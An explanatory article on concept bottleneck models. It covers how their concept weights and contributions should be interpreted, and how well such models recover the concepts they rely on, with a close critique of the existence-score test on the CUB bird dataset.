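# Whether concept bottleneck models recover the concepts they rely on

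## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does recovering a concept mean?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, that makes its prediction in two stages. It first scores a fixed list of named concepts in the input, such as "white throat" or "hooked bill". It then predicts a label, such as the species of a bird, from those scores alone. People can read and edit these scores, whereas an ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels to label without producing any. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) named the design and gave it its present form, though researchers had built similar systems for recognising faces and animals as early as 2009.

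### The two parts of the model

A concept bottleneck model might identify a bird's species from a photograph, x. The concept predictor, g, turns the photograph into concept scores, one number per concept. The label predictor, f, predicts the species from those scores alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

In the bird model that Koh and colleagues built, g is a large image network with 112 outputs and f is a single linear layer. For each species, that layer multiplies every concept score by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The model predicts the species with the highest total. Each product is one concept's contribution to the total. If the weight on "hooked bill" for some species is 2 and the score on a photograph is 0.9, the concept adds 1.8 to that species' total. An explanation of the decision is usually just a list of the concepts with the largest contributions.

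Their other model grades knee X-rays, using 36,369 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. g scores ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and f, a small three-layer network, predicts severity on a four-level scale. Radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. A doctor who doubts a grade of "severe" can check whether the model scored the joint space as narrow, and can change that score if the X-ray shows otherwise.

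### Three ways to train it

Each training example must include an input, its true label and the true value of every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these examples.

In independent training the two parts do not meet until training is over. The concept predictor learns to predict the concept labels from images, while the label predictor learns to predict the class from the true concept values. Once in use, f has to work from g's imperfect scores, which it never encountered in training. Sequential training removes that mismatch: developers train g first and then train f on the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

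Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ℓⱼ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts, yᵢ is the true label and cᵢⱼ the true value of concept j. The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises wrong concept scores. The concept-supervision weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. As λ falls towards zero, the model turns into an ordinary classifier with concept names written on one of its layers; as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which came to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

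The jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the bird test photographs, compared with about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for a standard network trained without concepts. On the X-rays, all three schemes did at least as well as the standard network. But joint training may distort the concepts, because it lets the model adjust its version of a concept to suit the label. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that when λ is small, g is shaped mostly by the label loss, so a concept's score can rise because of some other feature that helps with classification. A concept's score can also depend on the wrong feature when λ is large. If every winged object in the training images appears against a blue background, even a concept predictor trained only on concept labels may learn to score "wings"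 from the blue.

In both the sequential and joint schemes, f learns how to use each concept score from the scores themselves, and the concept's name plays no part in that learning. If the output named "hooked bill" separates the species well, f will put weight on it, whatever that output measures.

### Models that need fewer concept labels

Labelling every concept in every training image is expensive, and most datasets have no such labels. Much of the work on concept bottleneck models since 2020 has tried to remove the need for them.

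A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is built on a trained network, which stays frozen. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) ran about fifty pairs of images per concept through such a network, with the concept present in one image of each pair and absent from the other. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept, and a new image's concept score is the length of its activations along that direction. A sparse linear predictor, with most of its weights at or near zero, then predicts the label from the concept scores. The example images need not come from the task's own data. To classify everyday objects, for instance, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concepts from a separate collection of annotated images. Where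 the concepts were too few to predict the label well, they added a second predictor that uses the activations directly. This restores accuracy, but it also lets the model use information that doesn't pass through the concepts.

Other models take their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text that can rate how well a phrase fits an image. Such machine-made labels are called surrogate labels. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the language model GPT-3 to list the features that identify each class. They used the vision-language model CLIP to rate every training image against every phrase, then trained a layer whose scores rise and fall with those ratings. Their model identified 74.3% of the bird photographs correctly without using any of the human attribute labels. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues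 (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, trained no concept predictor and used CLIP's rating as the concept score. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, objected that the concepts predicted by earlier models of this sort often did not match the image. They used an object detector instead, and counted a concept as present only where the detector drew a box for it with enough confidence. This family overlaps with the post-hoc one, since several of these models are also built on a frozen network.

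Forcing everything through single scores lowers accuracy when the concept list leaves out things that matter for the label. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced the concept embedding model in *Concept Embedding Models*. It computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model estimates a probability p that the concept is present and gives the label predictor the mixture p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector). If the model wrongly gives a concept a probability of 0.1, a person can correct it by setting p to 1, so that the label predictor receives the pure "present" vector. An explanation shows only the probabilities, but the label predictor uses the vectors, which can hold much more information than whether the concept is present.

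### The bird dataset behind most of the evidence

Research on these models relies heavily on one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found CUB in 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020; the next most common dataset appeared in 22. Much of what researchers know about concept recovery therefore comes from photographs of birds and the way one team of annotators described them.

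*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, taken from Flickr. Paid online workers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, nearly all of them about the colour, pattern or shape of some part of the bird. The belly colour group, for example, has 15 attributes. Workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, which later let researchers check whether a concept predictor responds to the right region of the picture.

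Most concept bottleneck models train on a processed version of these labels. A single worker, not a bird expert, judged the attributes of each photograph, and workers disagreed over near-synonyms, so one would call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs carried the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it, including those in which the wings are out of sight. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which reduced the 312 attributes to 112. The resulting labels are class-level, meaning they are identical for all images of a species, whereas the workers' original labels were image-level. The knee X-rays kept image-level labels, so two knees with the same grade can differ in their findings. Class-level labels are more consistent,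 but they make it harder to tell whether a model detects a concept or recognises a species that usually has it.

### What the two promises require

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, attribute the design's appeal to two promises beyond accuracy. A person can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it, and can correct the decision by correcting those concepts. In such a correction, called an intervention, someone replaces a concept score with the right value and f predicts the label again. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a clinician checking a skin image for melanoma. The clinician would ask whether the image really shows the streaks that the model reports, and whether streaks change the prediction in a medically sensible direction.

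The clinician's second question is about reliance, or how much the prediction depends on a concept's score. If the label predictor is linear and gives the concept zero weight, correcting the score cannot change the label, and citing the concept does not explain it. The first question is about concept recovery, or how well the score matches whether the concept is really present in the input. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery formally, calling a set of concept scores faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concept values, averaged over the task's own images. Under the usual error measures, such a score equals the probability that the concept is present, given the image. Averaging over the task's own images matters because a direction that picks out stripes in one collection of photographs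 may pick out something else in another.

A model can recover a concept in this sense without using the evidence a person would use. A score for "curved beak" that responds to the shape of the whole bird could match the truth on nearly every photograph, as long as body shape and beak shape are closely correlated. Researchers use the term grounding for whether the score responds to that evidence, which here is the beak.

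Reliance and recovery both come in degrees, and both describe a concept across many images rather than in a single one. Splitting each roughly into high and low gives four cases.

| | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on | The explanation cites the concept and the image shows it. Correcting an occasional error moves the label as the person intends. | The explanation cites the concept, but its score tracks something else. A correction may move the label in ways the person did not intend. |
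| Not relied on | The score is right, but the decision hardly depends on it. A correction changes little. | The score is wrong, but the error barely touches the label and seldom appears in the explanation. |

Both promises hold only in the top left cell, and the top right cell is the problem. The bottom row is mostly harmless to someone reading an explanation, because the explanation leaves out concepts with small contributions.

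Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc models on the bird photographs and found that in many cases even the concepts that mattered most for a decision were absent from the image. They illustrate the point with a rhinoceros. If a model's most important concept for that label is the horn, a reader expects to see a horn in the picture. If there is no horn, the explanation is false about the picture, even though it is accurate about the model's arithmetic, since the output named "horn" did add a great deal to the total. Readers take a cited concept to describe both the arithmetic and the picture, and nothing in the explanation helps them separate the two. Because explanations rank concepts by contribution, a badly detected concept also appears higher in the list when the model relies on it heavily, and readers are most likely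 to notice and believe it there.

A correct label does not reveal the problem either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly detects a necktie in a portrait and then uses it to tell male from female celebrities. The prediction can still be right. Someone who monitors only label accuracy would then miss the error, and someone who reads the explanation would get a wrong idea of how the model tells the two groups apart. A careful reader can check the picture for a horn or a necktie, but a reader without medical training cannot do the same for "cyst" or "irregular streaks".

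The problem described under training also undermines correction. Suppose the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the photograph. The label predictor f has then learned to use that score as evidence of species. Saralajew and colleagues argue that when a person looks at the beak and changes the score, f still uses the new value as evidence of species, so the resulting change in the label no longer reflects what the person saw.

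## What does the weight on a concept tell you?

When the label predictor is a single linear layer, the weight on a concept is the amount a class's total changes when the concept's score rises by one. Researchers often take a larger weight to mean that the prediction relies more on the concept. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026), for example, defines a concept's importance for a class as the absolute value of its weight. But reliance also depends on how much the concept's score varies between images, on the weights for the other classes, and on what the other concept scores contain.

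### Weight and contribution

A weight is the same for every photograph, whereas a contribution (weight times score) belongs to one. Suppose a model has these weights for a species A and produces these scores for one picture:

| Concept | Weight for A | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Hooked bill | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Striped wing | −1.5 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

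The total for species A is 1.75, plus a constant. "Striped wing" has a large weight but little effect on this total, because its score is close to zero. On a photograph with a wing score of 0.9, it would contribute −1.35 and cancel three quarters of the throat's contribution.

Aysel and colleagues call a concept's weight its global importance and its contribution its local importance. They warn against measuring either by the score alone. You need the weights to stop a model from using a concept altogether, and the contributions to understand one decision.

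A short list of top contributions can still leave out much of the basis for a decision. Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, far more than the five or so concepts that an explanation usually shows. Srivastava and colleagues compared explanations from several models and found that in two earlier designs, including Oikarinen's, a significant part of the total contribution came from concepts outside the top of the list.

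### Scale, zero points and absent concepts

If a developer multiplies every "hooked bill" score by ten and divides its weights by ten, all predictions stay the same, but the weight for species A falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Weights are therefore comparable only if the scores are on the same scale, which they often aren't. Depending on the design, a concept score may be a probability, an unbounded number, a length along a direction or a rating from CLIP. Even within one model, some scores vary much more than others.

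The usual remedy is to standardise each concept's scores by subtracting their average over the training images and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Srivastava and colleagues do this before fitting the label predictor, as do Yan, Feng and colleagues in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026). A weight then gives the effect of a typical-sized change in the score. If the throat scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the bill scores have one of 0.5, the equivalent weights on standardised scores are 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the throat and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the bill, so the bill's weight is now slightly larger.

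Subtracting the average also shifts the zero point of the concept scores. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that a network can offset a constant shift in its inputs by adjusting its constant term, without changing its weights or predictions. But each concept's contribution changes, because it is the weight multiplied by the shifted score.

Standardising the scores can even reverse a contribution's sign. Suppose the "striped wing" scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The photograph's score of 0.1 becomes −1, the weight of −1.5 becomes −0.3, and the contribution goes from −0.15 to +0.3. The constant term falls by 0.45 to compensate, so the prediction is the same. Both contributions are correct, but they use different baselines. The faint sign of stripes counts slightly against species A compared with a score of zero, but in its favour compared with the average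 score of 0.3.

An absent concept can therefore rightly support a class, when its weight and score are both negative. *CE-FAM* (2025), which presents a method for explaining ordinary image classifiers through concepts, reports that "yellow", a trait of the goldfinch, counted heavily against the label "indigo bunting". Finding no yellow on a bird would then be a good reason to favour the bunting over the goldfinch. Srivastava and colleagues observe that Oikarinen and colleagues' model often cites concepts negatively, and they consider such explanations less informative. That is fair, since a list of things a bird lacks describes it poorly, but "no striped wing" can still be true. An absent concept near the top of an explanation points to a detection error only if the model scored it as present, which complicates any measure that only counts how many top-ranked concepts appear in the image.

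### Only differences between classes count

Most label predictors turn the class totals into probabilities with the softmax function. If tₖ is the total for class k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(tₖ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every total multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding a constant δ to one concept's weight for every class doesn't change the probabilities either, because it raises every total by the same amount, δ times that concept's score.

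Adding 5 to the "white throat" weight for every species raises the throat's contribution to species A from 1.8 to 6.3 but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Subtracting 5 instead gives −2.7, so the throat appears to count against the species. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, make this argument about heatmaps, pictures that highlight the image regions behind a classifier's decision, but it applies to any linear layer followed by a softmax. To fix the problem, they trained a second final layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so shifting the weights does change the output. They then kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. For one standard network on the bird photographs, the new layer reduced the average drop from 44% to 14%, but a few other combinations of network and heatmap method got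 worse.

In a softmax model, only the differences between classes have a fixed meaning. Here is the same photograph with a second species, B, whose weights are 1.9, −1.5 and −1.0:

| Concept | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White throat | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| Hooked bill | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Striped wing | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.44 |

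Nearly all of species A's lead over the other species comes from the bill, because the white throat supports both almost equally. An explanation of "species A" would still rank the throat first by a wide margin. Oikarinen and colleagues allow this kind of comparison by drawing the weights for two similar classes, such as "orange" and "lemon", side by side. With many classes, one can subtract a concept's average weight across all of them, which removes any constant added to all of its weights.

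Yang and colleagues' model passes each concept's weights through a softmax across the classes, so that the weights are all positive and sum to one. This determines the constant, but it also means that a concept can count against a class only by having a smaller weight for that class than for others.

Training often settles the constant too, because many developers penalize large weights. *FedBARE* (2026) notes that such a shift can change the penalty without changing any prediction. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when a concept's weights average zero across the classes, and a penalty on absolute weights is smallest when their median is zero. The trained model then has one definite set of weights, but the constant in them comes from the penalty and gives no information about birds.

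This ambiguity affects some of the published evidence. For each concept, Aysel and colleagues compared a post-hoc model's weights across the 200 bird species with the annotators' values for those species. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposed. "Black eye" scored −0.63. Most of the species have black eyes, so the annotators' list is nearly constant, and its similarity to the weights depends mainly on the sign of the average weight. The softmax leaves that average undetermined, so the negative score does not necessarily show a serious failure. Aysel and colleagues also found many mismatches when they used average concept scores in place of weights, so their wider finding does not depend on this case.

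### Concepts that share or trade weight

Birds with white throats often have white bellies. If a model gave the two concepts identical scores on every photograph, its predictions would depend only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 would be interchangeable. A penalty on squared weights is lowest for an even split. A penalty on absolute weights, the kind that makes a layer sparse, is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. A zero weight on "white belly" may therefore mean only that "white throat" already supplies the same information. Real scores are rarely identical, but the more closely two of them agree, the less the data determine how the weight is divided between them.

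Other importance measures also have to divide credit among overlapping concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes two ways the scores can be misleading. Measuring each concept alone inflates every score, because each concept gets full credit for what it shares with others. If a measure counts only what a concept adds to the rest, an important concept can score almost zero. Shapley values, which average a concept's effect over every order in which the concepts could be added, split the shared part evenly. *ReCBM* (2026) multiplies the prediction's sensitivity to a concept by how hard it is to reconstruct that concept from the others, so a concept with close substitutes ranks lower.

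A score that contains no information about the class can also get a large weight because of correlation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so the channels get equally large weights, 1 and −1, even though only the first contains the brain signal.

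In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel gets that weight because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so combining the two cancels much of it.

The same thing could happen in a bird model. Suppose the "white throat" score rises with both white feathers and bright light, while a badly learned "white wing" score mostly tracks the light. The label predictor can then subtract the wing score to correct the throat score for lighting. This gives the wing concept a large negative weight for a reason unrelated to wings.

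For linear models, Haufe and colleagues correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how the inputs vary together. Up to a scaling factor, the result shows how strongly each input varies with the classifier's output. In the example with twice the weight on the second channel, the corrected values are 1 and 0, as they should be. The corrected values are a better guide to which scores carry evidence about the class, but they don't describe what happens when someone edits a score. If a person changes the "white wing" score by hand, the total changes by the original weight times the size of the edit, whatever the score was measuring.

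### Removing a concept and recording the change

A more direct way to measure reliance is to remove a concept and see how much the prediction changes. This also works when the label predictor has several layers, as in the knee X-ray model, and a concept therefore has no single weight per class.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) sets a concept's score to zero, records the absolute change in the true class's total, and averages this over many images. In a linear model, the change on one image is the size of the concept's contribution: 1.8 for the throat, 0.1 for the bill and 0.15 for the wing. Rescaling the scores no longer affects the result, because the weights change to compensate. But the measure still depends on where the scores' zero point is, and adding 5 to every throat weight would raise the throat's value to 6.3.

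Recording the change in the predicted probability avoids the softmax problem. If A and B are the only two species and have equal constants, the model gives A a probability of 61%. This falls to 59% without the throat score and 51% without the bill score, and rises to 62% without the wing score. The bill is now the most important concept, which matches the differences between the two species. Replacing a score with its average, instead of zero, stops the result from depending on the choice of zero point. It also avoids a problem with yes-or-no scores, where zero means that a feature is absent, not that it is unknown.

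A deletion curve extends the test to many concepts. Alshami and colleagues rank the concepts for each class by the effect of removing them, then remove them one at a time, most important first, and plot the model's accuracy. An insertion curve starts with every concept removed and restores them in the same order. The area under each curve summarises it. If the model depends on a few concepts, accuracy falls quickly under deletion, so the area is small, and recovers quickly under insertion, so the area is large.

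On the bird photographs, five of the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested had deletion areas between 0.07 and 0.11, while the concept embedding model had 0.47. The researchers conclude that the concept embedding model spreads its evidence over many more concepts. The comparison is reasonable because all six models classified between 70% and 74% of the birds correctly. It would be misleading on PartImageNet, a collection of objects with labelled parts. Three models with yes-or-no concept scores had deletion areas of about 0.01 there, but their accuracy started at only 9% or 10%, so it could not fall far.

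Researchers can also use deletion curves to compare measures of importance, since deleting concepts in the order of a better ranking should make the prediction collapse sooner. *FaCT* (2025) cautions that these comparisons must use the same concepts from the same layer. Otherwise, a difference between curves may come from the number of concepts or from how the evidence is spread among them.

Removing a concept does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. If "white throat" and "white belly" duplicate each other and share the weight, removing one leaves half the evidence in place. Removal also doesn't reveal when a score serves only to cancel noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists two similar tests among the methods that give importance to such inputs: shuffling one input's values between examples, and altering an image's pixels in order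 of importance.

None of these measures shows whether the model detected the concept correctly, because they use only the scores, the label predictor and the true class. Swapping the names "white throat" and "hooked bill" on the model's outputs would not change the measured reliance on either output. Alshami and colleagues also tested the six bird models on synthetic images in which one attribute of a bird had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases. The model with the smallest deletion area, and so the sharpest dependence on a few concepts, detected it in 34%.

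## Are the concepts that count most for a decision present in the image?

In January 2025, Aysel and colleagues tested whether a model's most important concepts appear in the picture. Using a post-hoc concept bottleneck model for the bird photographs, they ranked concepts by their contribution to each decision and checked the top ones against the concept labels. The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of the test photographs.

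### The model and the existence score

The model follows Yuksekgonul and colleagues' design. Its frozen network is a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, already trained to recognise the 200 species. For each of the 112 concepts, Aysel and colleagues took 100 photographs that show it and 100 that don't, then found the concept's direction with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest margin. A single linear layer predicts the species from the resulting concept scores, which can be positive or negative.

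The researchers tried ten settings for the support vector machines, which gave species accuracies between 25.3% and 59.1%, and kept the most accurate model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 58.8% for theirs, so the copy is close. The same network without a bottleneck reached 75.4%. The model the researchers kept may not have the best concept scores of the ten, because they chose it by species accuracy.

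The existence score, which Aysel and colleagues call the concept existence metric, works on one photograph at a time. They rank the concepts by their contribution to the predicted species, take the top l, and compute

existence score = (number of the top l concepts labelled present) / l

They then average this score over the test photographs. For one picture of an American redstart, the top five concepts were "white throat", "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white". Only "plain head" and "black throat" are correct, so the score is 40%. "White throat" came first, although the picture clearly shows a black throat. A picture of a brown pelican scored zero. Its top five concepts included "mainly yellow" and "bill shorter than head", although a pelican's bill is much longer than its head.

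For comparison, the researchers also ranked the concepts by weight alone and by concept score alone:

| Photographs | Concepts ranked by | Top 1 present | Top 3 present | Top 5 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test photographs | Contribution | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| | Concept score | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| | Weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Correctly classified only | Contribution | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
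| | Concept score | 85.4% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| | Weight | 48.5% | 46.8% | 44.8% |

Since the model classified 59.1% of the photographs correctly, the figures imply that the concept contributing most to its prediction was present in about 40% of the misclassified ones. This share should be lower than for correctly classified photographs, because the contributions are calculated with the wrong species' weights. But even in correctly classified photographs, the top concept was absent almost half the time.

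### Why ranking by score looks so much better

The concept with the highest score was present in 84.3% of the photographs, so the model might seem to detect concepts well and then lose its way in the last layer. A small invented example shows how the two rankings can disagree even if every concept score is sensible. Suppose the model produces these numbers for a bird with black eyes and a black throat:

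| Concept | Present? | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black eye | Yes | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Black throat | Yes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| White throat | No | −1.5 | −0.9 | 1.35 |

The photograph's existence score for its top concept is 100% when concepts are ranked by score, which puts "black eye" first, but zero when they are ranked by contribution, which puts "white throat" first.

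"Black eye" drops from first to last because nearly every species has black eyes. Its score can be high on almost any photograph, but it does little to distinguish species, so the label predictor is unlikely to give it a large weight. "White throat" rises to the top because its score and weight are both negative. The model correctly detects no white throat, and that absence counts in the species' favour.

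Real models can also misdetect concepts, and a large weight then moves a misdetected concept up the ranking by contribution. The concepts with the highest scores tend to be ones that the model detects confidently or that most birds have. Ranking by contribution also favors concepts with large weights, which don't indicate that the model detects those concepts well. As the previous section explained, a concept can get a large weight because its score helps cancel noise in another concept's score.

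The 84.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how accurately the model detects concepts. A program that output "black eye" for every photograph would score well on this test without using the image.

### Comparing concepts with labels across species

The existence score applies to single decisions. Aysel and colleagues also defined a global importance score to measure whether the model uses each concept for the right species overall. For each concept, this score is the cosine similarity between 200 numbers from the model, one per species, and the annotators' 200 values.

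The score has three versions, which differ in the numbers taken from the model:

1. the concept's weights for the 200 species;
2. its average score on the correctly classified photographs of each species;
3. the product of the two, which is roughly its average contribution.

The researchers also turned the comparison round and computed a score for each species across its 112 concepts.

The results look poor. In the first version, the concepts' values range from −0.63 for "black eye" to 0.64 for "solid tail pattern", and about a dozen are negative. The highest value for any species is 0.48, for the Pacific loon, and the spotted catbird's is −0.02. In the second version, more than forty of the 112 concepts have negative values. In the third, nearly all the values are positive, but most lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Aysel and colleagues conclude that the low and negative values cast doubt on the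 model's explanations.

But cosine similarity depends on the zero point of the weights, which is arbitrary in the first version. If the first two of three species have a white throat, the labels are 1, 1 and 0. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 have a similarity of 0.82 with these labels. Subtracting 2 from each weight gives −1, −1 and −3, and the similarity falls to −0.43. Both sets of weights produce exactly the same predictions because of the softmax.

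The second version doesn't use the weights, so the softmax cannot affect it, but the zero point of the concept scores can. Suppose only one of four species has some trait, and the average scores are −1 for that species and −3 for the other three. These averages perfectly separate the species with the trait from the others, yet the similarity is −0.19. A negative value in this version therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model confuses the species.

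"Black eye" shows both effects. It scores −0.63 in the first version, 0.82 in the second and −0.33 in the third. As the previous section explained, the similarity for this concept depends mainly on whether the model's numbers are above or below zero on average, so −0.63 and 0.82 are both poor measures of how well the model recognises black eyes.

The third version has the opposite weakness, because it produces positive values too easily. Contributions to a correctly predicted species tend to be positive, and so are the labels. If a quarter of the species have a trait, a list of 200 identical positive numbers has a similarity of 0.5 with the labels, although it contains no information about which species have the trait. Most of the published values are no higher than 0.5.

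The first two versions can be fixed by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. This turns the cosine into the ordinary correlation coefficient, which does not depend on the arbitrary zero point. Both invented examples would then score a perfect 1. Some of the low published values may well come from badly detected concepts, but without this correction we cannot tell which ones.

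### What counts as a good existence score?

The existence score is easier to interpret, but it needs to be compared with how often a concept picked at random would be present. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as bill shape or breast colour. If every bird had exactly one concept from each group, 28 of the 112 would be present, or 25%. This is only an estimate, because a bird can have more than one concept from a group or none. For example, a wing can have two colours, while a bird with a red belly has nothing in the belly colour group because "red" was too rare to stay on the list.

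The top concept by contribution is present about twice as often as a random one, and the top five are also present clearly more often than chance. The explanations therefore contain information about the picture, but far less than a reader would assume. Ranking by weight does worse. On the misclassified photographs, the figures in the table imply that the top concept by weight was present about 26% of the time, which is no better than chance.

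### When absence is good evidence

The existence score counts every absent concept as a failure, even when the model rightly uses the absence as evidence, as with "no white throat". This may have happened with the redstart, which has a black throat, though three of its top five concepts involve white. The model could have treated the lack of white as evidence for a redstart, or it could have wrongly detected white. The published example gives only the names of the concepts and whether each is present, so we can't tell which.

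The definition ranks concepts by the "magnitude" of their contribution. If this means size regardless of sign, the top-ranked concepts can include some that counted against the predicted species. Because of the softmax problem, the ranking also depends on the arbitrary constant in the weights.

Other bird models also use absence as evidence. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) calculates each concept's share of one prediction, using a measure that can be above zero even when the concept's score is zero. "Medium size" and "black throat" have the largest shares, at 4.7% and 4.6%, but "brown upperparts" and "white crown", which both score 0, account for 3.4% and 3.0%. Because even the largest shares are small, leaving out the absent concepts would remove a good part of the explanation.

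It is unknown how many of the failures in Aysel and colleagues' test are of this kind, but the ranking by weight suggests that not all of them are. A higher score for the concept with the largest positive weight for a species favours that species, so one would expect the bird to have that concept. Yet the concept with the largest weight was present in only 48.5% of correctly classified photographs. This check is rough because the softmax constant can also change which weight is largest, and because it assumes that the researchers ranked the weights by signed value.

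### Errors in the labels

Label errors may explain some of the failures. Aysel and colleagues describe their labels as image-level, but they use the 112-concept version of the dataset, which Koh and colleagues built with class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that those class-level labels match the workers' original judgements on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the judgements that workers were sure of raised agreement to about 84%, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the mismatch.

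They give three reasons for the conflicts. A concept typical of the species may not be visible in a given photograph, as legs often aren't. The majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between the sexes. And the workers made mistakes, such as recording the colour of a tail when the photograph showed only the bird's head.

In 64% to 65% of the conflicts, the worker saw the concept but the class-level label is "absent". For example, if most photographs of a species show males with black throats, but the females have pale ones, the vote labels every bird of that species as black-throated. A model that correctly cites a female's pale throat then fails the test.

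The opposite error makes the model look better than it is. If it relies on "grey leg" for a species with grey legs, the concept is counted as present even when a branch hides the legs. A rough calculation suggests that this error matters at least as much. Out of 100 image–concept pairs, the worker and the label disagree on about 18. In 12 of these the worker saw a concept labelled absent, and in 6 the worker did not see a concept labelled present. If 25 of the 100 pairs are labelled present, workers contradict 6 of those 25 labels (24%) and 12 of the other 75 (16%).

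At those rates, replacing the class-level labels with the workers' judgements would lower the model's score on correctly classified photographs from 55.4% to around 49%, with a loss of about 13 percentage points partly offset by a gain of about 7. This assumes that labels for the top-ranked concepts are wrong as often as labels for the rest, which may not be true. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that label errors explain most of the missing concepts.

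### What the result establishes

Aysel and colleagues call their metrics "sanity checks" that the model identifies concepts correctly, and say that the metrics don't directly measure how useful an explanation is. They also note that post-hoc models were designed for efficiency, and expect that a model trained on concept labels for every image would do better, though they did not test one. Few datasets have the labels that the existence score needs, so developers could end up tuning their models to this one bird dataset. Extending the test to new data need not take much work, however, because someone only has to label the few top-ranked concepts in each image.

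The result about explanations largely holds despite these objections. A reader who looks in the image for the concept at the top of this model's list will often not find it, and can't tell from the explanation whether the model misread a throat or correctly noticed that it wasn't white.

The result is much weaker evidence about concept recovery. It doesn't establish that the model misdetects half of the concepts it relies on, since some of the absent ones may have had suitably low scores. Printing the sign of each score and weight beside the concept's name would help the reader and the researcher, because anyone can check "no white throat" against the picture. The experiment also covers a single post-hoc model, so the 49.3% is little evidence about models of other kinds.

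### Later versions of the test

*xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, lists the global importance and existence scores among the standard ways to evaluate concept bottleneck models. It also lists a third metric, from the same paper as those two scores, which checks whether a concept's heatmap covers the right part of the bird. Other researchers have since run tests similar to the existence score on other models.

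The closest work is *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also ranked concepts by contribution, but asked GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, whether each top concept was present in the image. This avoids class-level labels and works for concept lists that nobody has annotated, but it depends on how well GPT-4o can see small details, such as a patch of colour on a bird. It also still counts a concept that is not in the image as a failure, even when the model was right to use its absence as evidence.

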